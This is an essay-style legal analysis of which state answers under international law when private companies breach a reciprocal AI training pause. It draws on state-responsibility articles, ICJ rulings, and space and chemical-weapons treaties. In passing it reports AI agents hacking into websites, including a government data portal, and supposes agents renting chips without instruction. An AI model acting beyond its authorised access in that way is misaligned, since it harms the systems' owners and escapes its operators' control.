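# When a State Answers for a Breach of an AI Pause by Private Companies, on Foreign Computers or Through Open Weights

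## Reciprocal pauses and the question of who answers for a breach

In a reciprocal pause, rival states agree to halt specified AI development, each on condition that the other does the same. The idea comes from arms control. A state that stops alone may hand its rival the lead, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can trust others to do likewise. The comparison with arms control is imperfect because governments own the missiles they promise to dismantle, whereas private companies train most of the leading AI models, sometimes on computers rented abroad, and some publish their models for anyone to download. A government can therefore keep every promise about its own conduct while a company from its own country does what the pause forbids.

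In an invented case, states A and B have joined the pause, and each has promised to halt training runs of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company with its headquarters in A sets up a subsidiary in C, a country that has not joined. The subsidiary rents 10,000 AI chips in a data centre there and uses them for 100 days to train a model well over the limit. A manufacturer in B exported the chips under a licence from B's government. A's ministry says it knew nothing. B's intelligence service finds out about the training run on day 60.

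Whether A has broken the pause, and what follows if it has, raises three questions: whose conduct the training run was, whether that conduct breached an obligation, and what B may do in response. The first two correspond to the elements of a wrongful act in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. A state commits a wrongful act when an act or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state.

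A has a good argument that the training was not its own conduct. Its officials trained nothing, and international courts require proof of close direction or control before they treat a private company's acts as a state's own. But the words "failure to act" give B another argument. If A's ministry could have stopped the subsidiary and did not, that inaction is A's own conduct, and B does not have to attribute the company's acts to A.

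Whether there was a breach depends on what A promised. "A will not train" covers A's government and perhaps nobody else. "A will ensure that its companies do not train" probably covers the subsidiary. "No such training on A's territory" does not cover the run, because it took place in C. The condition in a reciprocal pause is ambiguous in the same way. If B halts as long as A halts, "A" could mean only the government or everyone in the country.

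### What the limit counts, and what a training run leaves behind

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Suppose each of the 10,000 rented chips can carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. Running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real runs waste much of that capacity, but at 40 percent use the total is still about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the limit.

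Treaty designers like such a limit because nobody has to judge how capable the model is. Inspectors could also monitor projects of this size, which Baker and colleagues put at thousands of chips over several months, without intruding on small ones. But the measure is crude because, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, better data and algorithms keep improving models under a fixed cap. A pause that limits only operations therefore lets companies make a good deal of progress lawfully.

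After training a model, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which it can later cut off, or it can publish them as open weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Nobody can recall a published file. Modifying a finished model also usually takes far less compute than training one, so later developers can stay under the cap while building on a model whose training exceeded it. If the company from A published its model, laboratories in B could have it running within days, and B would be complaining of a breach that its own firms were profiting from.

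### Three states and four possible terms

Each of the three states has a different link to the run. A is the home state, where the developer, or the parent company that ultimately owns it, has its headquarters. C is the host state, where the computers are located. B is the supplier state, whose export rules govern the chips.

The three states also have different powers. A can forbid its company to act at home or abroad. President Trump claimed that sort of power in November 2026, when he said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres outside the country, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). C can inspect the building and cut off the electricity, but it has made no promise to anyone. B can refuse to supply the chips or put conditions on who may use them. The US Commerce Department did something like this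 on 16 November, when it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. B's double role as accuser and supplier is therefore realistic, because the United States is in B's position when a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country.

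The drafters of a pause have four terms to choose from, and the same facts come out differently under each.

| Term | When the state answers for a private breach | A's position in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution rule | Only if the conduct is legally its own, for example because it directed it | A does not answer, unless B can show that A directed the subsidiary |
| Due-diligence rule | If it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach | Depends on A's laws before the run and on what A did once it knew |
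| Strict rule | For any breach by its companies or on its territory, whatever care it took | A answers |
| No-fault trigger | Nobody need answer: the pause can end or change when a stated event occurs, whoever caused it | B may leave, or the limit changes, with no finding against A |

The three rules also call for different evidence. Under the attribution rule, B needs a record of what A's ministry told the company, and that record is in A. Under the due-diligence rule, B can create some of the evidence itself by warning A on day 60, after which A has 40 days to act or visibly fail to act. Under a strict rule, B needs to show only the size of the run and who owns the company. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe, such as devices that monitor chips and programmes for whistleblowers, would help most in establishing the size of the run and much less in showing who gave the order.

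A duty to cooperate with verification avoids the attribution problem, because turning an inspector away is the government's own act. Baker and colleagues note that a state might refuse to cooperate, and that an agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation in its own right.

The no-fault trigger, in its strong form, is the least familiar of the four. Finke reviewed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none with criteria that void the whole treaty. The terms mainly set out how a single state may leave. A clause that ended the pause for everyone if, for example, a laboratory in an outside country passed the limit would have little precedent. A milder clause could raise the limit and keep the rest of the pause in force, much like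 the cap Finke imagines, which members lift in steps.

### What the other side may do

On day 61, B wants either to make A shut the run down or to be free to train again itself. The term in the agreement largely determines whether B can lawfully get either.

The obvious reply to a breach is to suspend the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, allows this. The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, and a training cap is surely essential to a pause. If the treaty has three or more members, all except the one in breach must agree to suspend it altogether. A member acting alone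 must show that the breach specially affects it or radically changes every member's position. A breach that set off an arms race might well meet that last test.

Article 60 requires a breach by a party, and the company from A is not a party. Under an attribution rule, B has no claim under Article 60 without proof that A directed the run, however large the model is. If B resumes training anyway, B is itself in breach.

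Countermeasures have the same weakness. In law, a countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act, such as withholding something B owes A under another treaty, that B may commit to push A back into compliance. It must be proportionate, and B must first call on A to comply. It is lawful only against a state that has committed a wrongful act, so if B's accusation is mistaken, B becomes the wrongdoer. Ministries and newspapers also use the word for retaliation of any kind. China's Commerce Ministry threatened "countermeasures" in November over new US chip curbs, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

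B still has some options whether or not A is responsible for the breach. A state may always take unfriendly measures that no agreement forbids, and B, as the supplier state, can stop licensing chips for C without accusing anyone. That helps against the next training run, but the chips for this one have already been delivered.

Arms-control treaties also commonly let a member withdraw without any breach, if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, citing threats from states and groups outside the treaty rather than any Russian violation. Under a similar clause, B could withdraw over the data centre in C. Other states may still contest the withdrawal. Finke mentions that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

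The drawback of such a clause is delay, because withdrawal takes effect only after a notice period. Finke recommends four months for a cap on training compute, based on a case in which an outside country that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice at once could still stay ahead. In the invented case, though, the data centre already exists, so a 100-day run would finish before four months' notice expired, even if B gave notice on the first day of the run.

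A conditional pledge can lapse faster than a treaty obligation. If B had signed no treaty and only declared that it would hold back as long as no company from A trained above the limit, the run in C would end B's promise as soon as it passed the limit, with no notice or finding of fault. If B had instead said "as long as A honours its commitments", the pledge would lapse only if A had broken one, which would revive the dispute about A's responsibility. A pledge that can end immediately on B's own reading of the facts also gives A less reason to rely on it.

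A treaty with no exit clause would be hard to leave. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, bars withdrawal from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Otherwise, a state could leave only if another party breached the treaty, if all parties consented, or if it successfully argued under Article 62 that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this argument might succeed if an outside country gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That seems optimistic, because Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and anyone negotiating a pause will have discussed outside countries. The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed, and progress in C would make B's obligations more burdensome without extending them. A pause treaty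 with an attribution rule and no exit clause could therefore oblige B to keep pausing while a company from A trained models in C.

### The position in December 2026

No reciprocal pause is in force. The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel, but the announcements do not limit anyone's AI training.

Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and both governments then published the outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match. Each announces a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

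Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would call for using the channel or what each side would have to notify. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if something similar reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. So the question of whose conduct caused an incident arises even without a pause.

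Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in New York on 10 November, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not mention a slower pace, and he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

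The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington the next day, he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks includes this, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

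Trump's position on slowing AI development itself is fairly plain. In September he played down calls for his administration to step in, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In November he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

Beijing's position is harder to judge. In September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and others to slow AI down. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China so that America would stay ahead. Guo's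 reply is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that bound both sides equally.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before Shenzhen that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi may meet a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Some members of Congress want a pause, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

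The latest step was domestic. On 3 December, US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates under an accord the firms had signed with the White House. Each firm is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones concern how the firms monitor their models, and none caps a training run.

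## Court rulings on when private conduct counts as a state's own

If a pause agreement does not settle who answers for companies, general international law does. Its rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which also define a wrongful act. States never turned the articles into a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, treats the central ones as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

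By default, a state is not responsible for what private people or companies do. The Commission explains that responsibility should cover only what the state does as an organisation, and that private people act on their own account. The exceptions form a closed list, and four of them could matter to an AI company.

### The exceptions in the 2001 articles

Under Article 4, "conduct of any State organ shall be considered an act of that State". An organ can be a ministry, an army unit, a court or a town council, and the official's rank makes no difference. The state is responsible even if the work was commercial or its domestic law describes the body as independent. If A's defence ministry had rented the chips in C itself, B's case would be simple. It would still be simple if a team in the ministry had rented them against orders, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even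 when they exceed their authority.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that are "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority". The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. Training a commercial model looks much more like selling tickets than policing. If the government gave a laboratory the power to inspect other firms' models, those inspections might count as acts of the state, but the laboratory would still train its own models as a private company.

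Most disputes about a laboratory would fall under Article 8, which covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Instructions, direction or control is each enough alone, but it must relate to the conduct in dispute, so a ministry that tells a company where to build its offices has not directed its training runs.

Even state ownership does not satisfy Article 8 by itself. The Commission cites a claim over property that Iran's national oil company had seized. The tribunal that Iran and the United States set up after the 1979 revolution did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct it. In other cases the tribunal had evidence that Iran used its control of a company to get a particular result, and there it did hold the state responsible. (Trade lawyers have a long-running dispute of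 their own about when Chinese state-owned firms act for the government.)

Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct if it "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". States can agree to replace all of these default rules, because the Commission's list applies only in the absence of a "specific undertaking or guarantee". Some space, chemical weapons and nuclear treaties contain one.

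### Tehran Hostages: approval and adoption

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In its 1980 judgment the ICJ divided the events into two phases. For the first, the attack itself, it found no proof that the militants had acted for the state. Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, telephoned his congratulations that evening, but the court held that this did not change the private character of the attack.

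On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the deposed Shah. Other Iranian authorities complied with the policy and repeatedly endorsed it. The court held that this approval and the decision to continue the occupation had turned the occupation and the detention of the hostages into "acts of that State".

The International Law Commission drew on this ruling for Article 11 but required somewhat more than the court's word "approval" might imply. Governments often voice approval without accepting responsibility, so the adoption must be clear and unequivocal. If a minister in A called the model trained in C a national triumph, A would not have adopted the training run. A would adopt it if its cabinet answered B's complaint on day 61 by declaring the run a state project and ordering the company to finish it. The Commission also sees good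 reason to backdate an unqualified adoption, which could make A responsible for all 100 days.

### Nicaragua, Tadić and Srebrenica: how much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, arguing among other things that American control over the contras made all their conduct, including abuses against civilians, the conduct of the United States.

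The ICJ rejected that argument in 1986 after applying two tests. It first asked whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect part of its government, and found no clear evidence of control "in all fields". It then asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Heavy subsidies and general control over a dependent force did not prove this, because the contras could well have committed the abuses without American direction. The United States still lost much of the case. The court held that arming and financing the contras was the United States' own conduct and broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

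In 1999, the Appeals Chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control". Some charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. Financing and equipping the army would not have been enough, but Yugoslavia met the test because it also helped plan and supervise the army's operations. The prosecutor did not have to show that Belgrade had ordered any particular attack. The majority explicitly disagreed with the ICJ's reasoning in Nicaragua.

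The looser test would give B limited help because the Appeals Chamber meant it for groups organised on military lines. For a private individual or an unorganised group, the Chamber required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. A company has a hierarchy, so B could argue by analogy that the looser test applies, but neither test would make a government responsible if it had supplied only money and chips.

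The ICJ responded in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), its judgment in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had given those forces considerable military and financial support and had paid some of their officers' salaries. The court still held that the genocide was not Serbia's act. Bosnia had to show that Belgrade had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation where the violations occurred, and the evidence suggested that Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the killings themselves.

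The court gave two reasons for not using the overall control test. First, whether a war is international and whether a state is responsible for particular killings are different questions, so they don't need the same test. Second, the court thought this looser test would extend responsibility too far, since a state is responsible only for its own conduct.

Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought the effective control test unsuitable where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes, because it requires too much proof of control over each operation. He was writing about atrocities, but his objection has some force for an AI pause too, since a government that wants a forbidden model has little need to order a company to train it if the company is already eager to do so.

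Proof would be difficult for B in any case. Bosnia had seen redacted records of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, and the court declined to order Serbia to produce the full text. B could expect similar trouble getting the files of A's ministry.

### When the state answers for its own failure

The International Court of Justice still found that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent genocide in Srebrenica. The violation was Serbia's own failure to act, so the court did not need to attribute the killings to Serbia. It had reasoned the same way about the first phase of the Tehran embassy seizure, finding Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy even though the attackers were private.

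The reasoning goes back at least to the Corfu Channel case of 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible for failing to warn shipping of a danger it knew about. The court said that no state may knowingly allow "its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

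Albania denied knowing about the mines. The court did not presume that it knew merely because they lay in Albanian waters, but it let Britain rely more freely on inference because Britain had no access to evidence there. In the court's view, Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have mined it unnoticed.

Pulp Mills (2010) describes in more detail the care a state must take. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised foreign companies to build two mills on the river between the two countries. The court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor private operators as well as public ones. Argentina failed to prove that the one mill in operation had caused such damage. It won on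 procedure, because Uruguay had breached their treaty by authorising the mills before informing the joint river commission.

The 2007 judgment extended a duty of this kind beyond the state's own territory. Serbia had to use all means reasonably available to it, and how much it had to do depended on how far it could influence the people likely to commit genocide. Its political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence than any other state had. The duty began when Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. But Bosnia received no compensation, because it could not show that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre.

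### The 2025 climate opinion

Climate change raised this question for ordinary businesses, which produce much of the world's greenhouse gas. The ICJ addressed it in July 2025 (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Some governments had argued that they could not be held responsible for private emissions. The court replied that the question of attributing private conduct does not arise, because states have their own duty to regulate private emitters. The wrongful act is a state's failure to meet that duty, rather than the emission itself.

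The court said the duty requires a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. Licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels can be part of a wrongful failure to act. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and a state with more money and better institutions must do more. A state that lacks the capacity to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm.

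Under the opinion, a state can also commit a wrongful act without causing harm, and causation matters only when another state claims reparation. Since B mainly wants to stop the run or leave the pause, it would not need to show that the model had hurt anyone.

Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects this one to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges supported it. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the opinion contains relatively little about private actors. It covers activities within a state's "jurisdiction or control", which easily includes a power station at home. It does not settle how hard a government must press a parent company over what its subsidiary does abroad, which is A's situation.

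### Whether A owes B a duty to prevent

Each of these findings rested on an existing duty. Albania owed passing ships a warning, and Serbia had joined a convention whose members undertake to prevent genocide. In 2007 the court expressly declined to say whether states have a general duty to stop others from breaking international law. B would therefore have to show that A already had a duty of this kind.

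The Corfu Channel principle does not require A to stop the company's training run. It bars a state from knowingly letting its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, and the computers are in C. It also protects rights that the complaining state already has, and B's only right here comes from the pause. If A promised only that its government would not train, a company's run infringes no right of B's.

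The duty to prevent significant harm across borders is a better candidate. In 2025 the court agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is uncertain. B could argue that frontier training carries such risks. But the court was discussing the environment, and B would have to persuade judges that the duty extends to AI and that this run created a risk of significant harm. If governments agreed on those points, they would probably have written them into the pause.

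A promise to prevent is therefore more useful to B than a promise to abstain. The convention in the genocide case did not expressly forbid states to commit genocide themselves, but the court inferred that ban from the duty to prevent, since it would make no sense to oblige a state to stop others while leaving its own organs free to do the same. A duty to abstain does not imply a duty to prevent, because a state can refrain from training models while ignoring what its companies do.

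### One training run under five sets of facts

Suppose the pause does require each member to prevent its companies from exceeding the limit. The subsidiary of a company from A again carries out the run in C, and only A's part in it changes.

| What A did | Is the run A's own act? | Is there a due-diligence claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the run | Yes, under Article 8 | Yes, but B hardly needs it |
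| Paid part of the cost | Not without instructions, direction or control | Usually a strong one |
| Knew and did nothing | No | Yes, from the time A knew |
| Should have known | No | Depends on what reasonable checks would have found |
| Could not have known | No | No, if A's checks were reasonable |

If A's ministry orders the run, the run is A's act, even though the company is private and the work commercial. The case is harder if the order is vague, for example if the ministry told the company to build the best model it could by spring and the company went over the limit to do so. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A tribunal would ask whether exceeding the limit was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A would have a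 weak defence if its ministry had set a target no company could reach under the limit.

If A paid half the rent on the chips, Nicaragua suggests that the run is still the company's. But the payment is A's own act, just as funding the contras was the United States' own act. If the pause banned public money for runs above the limit, B could complain about the payment without proving control. The terms of the grant also matter, because a condition that the company train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be close to an instruction.

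Knowing about the run does not make it A's own conduct, because knowledge is not control. After B's warning on day 60, though, A could order the parent company to stop, block its payments for the chips and ask C's government to intervene. If A did nothing, it could not defend itself by arguing that the company would have ignored A. If A acted promptly and the company defied it, A would probably have met its duty, because due diligence requires effort rather than a guaranteed result.

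If A failed to act, B could also suspend the pause under Article 60, because an omission by A's government is a breach by a party. The omission would have to be serious enough to count as a material breach.

Whether A should have known depends on what a competent government would have noticed. A hundred-day rental of 10,000 chips involves contracts and large payments, and a parent company in A would normally have records of both. If A had never required its companies to report foreign training runs, its ignorance would be largely its own doing, and B could cite the court's insistence in 2025 on laws and active vigilance. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference abstract on harmful uses of AI that fall short of armed force, suggests similar duties for cloud providers, including identifying customers, keeping records and reporting defined high-risk activity. A could impose such rules only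 on providers within its reach, which may not include the data centre in C.

In 2007 the court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. By analogy, B could not complain that A's weak laws breached a duty to prevent until a company crossed the limit. B could complain earlier if the pause separately required each member to pass and enforce laws against crossing it.

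In the remaining case, A could not have discovered the run. The company might have hidden it behind shell firms and false accounts, or its AI agents might have rented the chips without being told to. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that state responsibility always depends on human conduct. She thinks an operator's conduct may be a poor basis for attribution when the operator has no real influence over what a system does, but that the outcome can still be traced to earlier human choices. She is writing about armed forces, whose members are organs of the state. For a private company's AI agents, the relevant choices by A would be the rules it had already set for such systems. If those rules were reasonable and A enforced them, B has no claim under the attribution or due-diligence rule, and only a strict rule or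 a no-fault trigger would give it a remedy.

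## Companies under the space, chemical weapons and nuclear treaties

The default rules on attribution do not apply where states have agreed on different ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is much stricter and makes governments answer for their companies' activities in space as well as their own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states promise only to outlaw private weapons work and punish it. The NPT has no comparable article on private suppliers, and the export business run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later exposed this gap.

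### The Outer Space Treaty and its launching states

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised in Article VI of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Companies may operate in space, but states "bear international responsibility for national activities" there, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

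Under Article VI, if an American company breaks the treaty in orbit, a complaining state does not have to prove that a US official ordered the breach. Nicaragua and Bosnia failed to attribute armed groups' conduct to a state because they could not prove this kind of state involvement. The complaining state must still show that the activity was "national" to the United States, and the treaty defines neither that word nor "appropriate". If a company has its headquarters in one country, its registration in another and its launch site in a third, any of the three could plausibly be responsible for it.

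Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The Liability Convention of 1972 calls any such state a "launching State" and sets out how a victim can claim. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, no matter how careful it was. It must pay for damage to another country's satellite only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. When several states take part in a launch, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the state that pays can then ask the others for a share. Providing the launch site counts as taking part.

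Canada invoked these rules after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over its north in 1978. It claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not test what happens when a company is at fault.

### Swarm's four satellites

Swarm Technologies, a start-up in Menlo Park, California, came closer to such a test. In April 2017 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to launch four very small satellites. The FCC refused in December because it doubted that anyone could track them reliably, according to ARRL, the American amateur radio association. Swarm had them launched anyway on 12 January 2018. They flew from an island off the Indian coast on an Indian government rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move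 fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018).

The FCC learned of the launch only in March and then set aside an approval it had given Swarm after the launch, In Compliance Magazine reported. By then, Swarm's ground stations in Georgia had exchanged signals with the satellites for more than a week. Under the settlement in the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted the unlawful launch and transmissions, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. Swarm must also file pre-launch reports for three years, according to Fortune (2018).

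Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the settlement was probably too small to deter anyone and expected the bad publicity to do more (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, 2018). His colleagues had already rejected a lower figure that FCC staff had negotiated. Swarm applied for a commercial constellation on 21 December 2018, the day after the FCC published the settlement. The FCC granted the application with conditions ten months later, in its *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019).

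So the company answered to its own regulator, and the money went to the US Treasury. No government appears to have made a claim against the United States or India. Under Article VI the launch was arguably an American national activity, which would make the United States responsible for it. But it would have had little to answer for, because flying four small radio satellites breaks no other rule in the treaty and the satellites hit nothing.

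It is harder to say whether the United States failed in its own duty to authorise and supervise. The aerospace engineer Moriba Jah reads Article VI to mean that no entity will operate in space without authorisation. On that reading the United States fell short in January 2018, whatever it did afterwards. American officials seem to take a more favourable view, since the FCC included Swarm among its enforcement cases in slides for the UN's space law subcommittee in 2024. A government could also argue that Article VI obliges it to require a licence and to act against anyone who flies without one, and the United States did both.

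If one of Swarm's satellites had struck a French one, France would have had to prove fault. Its best evidence would have been the FCC's refusal, which showed that Swarm knew the risk and launched anyway. India was certainly a launching state because it provided the rocket and the site. The United States probably was too, although lawyers can argue over whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys it. France could have claimed compensation from either government and left the two to divide the cost.

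The FCC also put pressure on the companies that carry satellites. In an April 2018 advisory, it warned launch providers about the disruption they would face if they had to remove an unauthorised satellite from a rocket, according to the technology site Teslarati. The Los Angeles Times reported that a launch broker later refused to deploy a customer's satellite, which may mean the warning worked.

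An AI pause that copied Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would be harsher on the home state than that treaty was on the United States, because the private act in space was harmless in itself, while in a pause the private act is what the parties have forbidden. If a company from state A was refused a licence to train above the limit and trained anyway, A would be in breach as soon as the run crossed the limit, and fining the company afterwards would not undo the breach.

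### The chemical weapons ban and citizens abroad

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise in Article I never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. That promise binds governments, and Article VII requires each of them to forbid individuals and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, to do what the convention forbids to states, and to make it a crime. A member also may not permit such activity in any place under its control, and must apply these criminal laws to its own citizens anywhere in the world.

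The duty about citizens abroad covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If the pause in the invented case had copied it, A's citizens at the data centre in C would be committing a crime under A's law. The subsidiary would not be if it were registered in C, and neither would an engineer from C. A could still prosecute the parent company for what it did at home, such as ordering the run or paying for it. A laboratory could exploit the wording by staffing the project with foreigners, which is easier when the work involves typing commands than when it involves handling nerve agent.

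Members must also set up a national authority and report their laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the convention. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from the London verification group VERTIC, explains that Article VI requires members to regulate and oversee their chemical industry. Like a training cap, this oversight depends on quantity. Governments must include in their annual declarations any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, an industrial chemical also used as a weapon in the First World War.

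Suppose a member has done all this and a chemist still makes sarin in a garage. The member has probably not broken the convention, because the default rules do not attribute the chemist's conduct to the state and Article VII requires the state only to pass a law and enforce it. The government must still investigate, prosecute, and help other members that ask for legal assistance.

The member would be in breach if it had never passed the law or had passed one without criminal penalties, and other members could complain before anyone had made anything. It would also be in breach if its police knew about the garage and did nothing, because tolerating the work amounts to permitting it. If an official supplied the chemist with ingredients, the state itself would have breached Article I by helping someone make a chemical weapon.

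For a pause, this model's advantage over the space model is that governments can accept it without making the whole agreement depend on every company obeying. The model's weakness is that outsiders can easily see whether a law exists but have trouble seeing whether anyone enforces it.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor of URENCO, a European uranium enrichment consortium. He went home in 1976 with secret plans for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that concentrate the fissile form of uranium for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Pakistan lacked the industry to build them, so Khan bought parts abroad through middlemen for a government laboratory that was later named after him. Those purchases were for Pakistan's own bomb, but he then used the same contacts to sell nuclear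 technology to other countries, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, a 2005 study by the US Congressional Research Service. Iran began receiving help in the late 1980s and Libya in the 1990s. American officials say North Korea also bought from him, which both Pakistan and North Korea deny.

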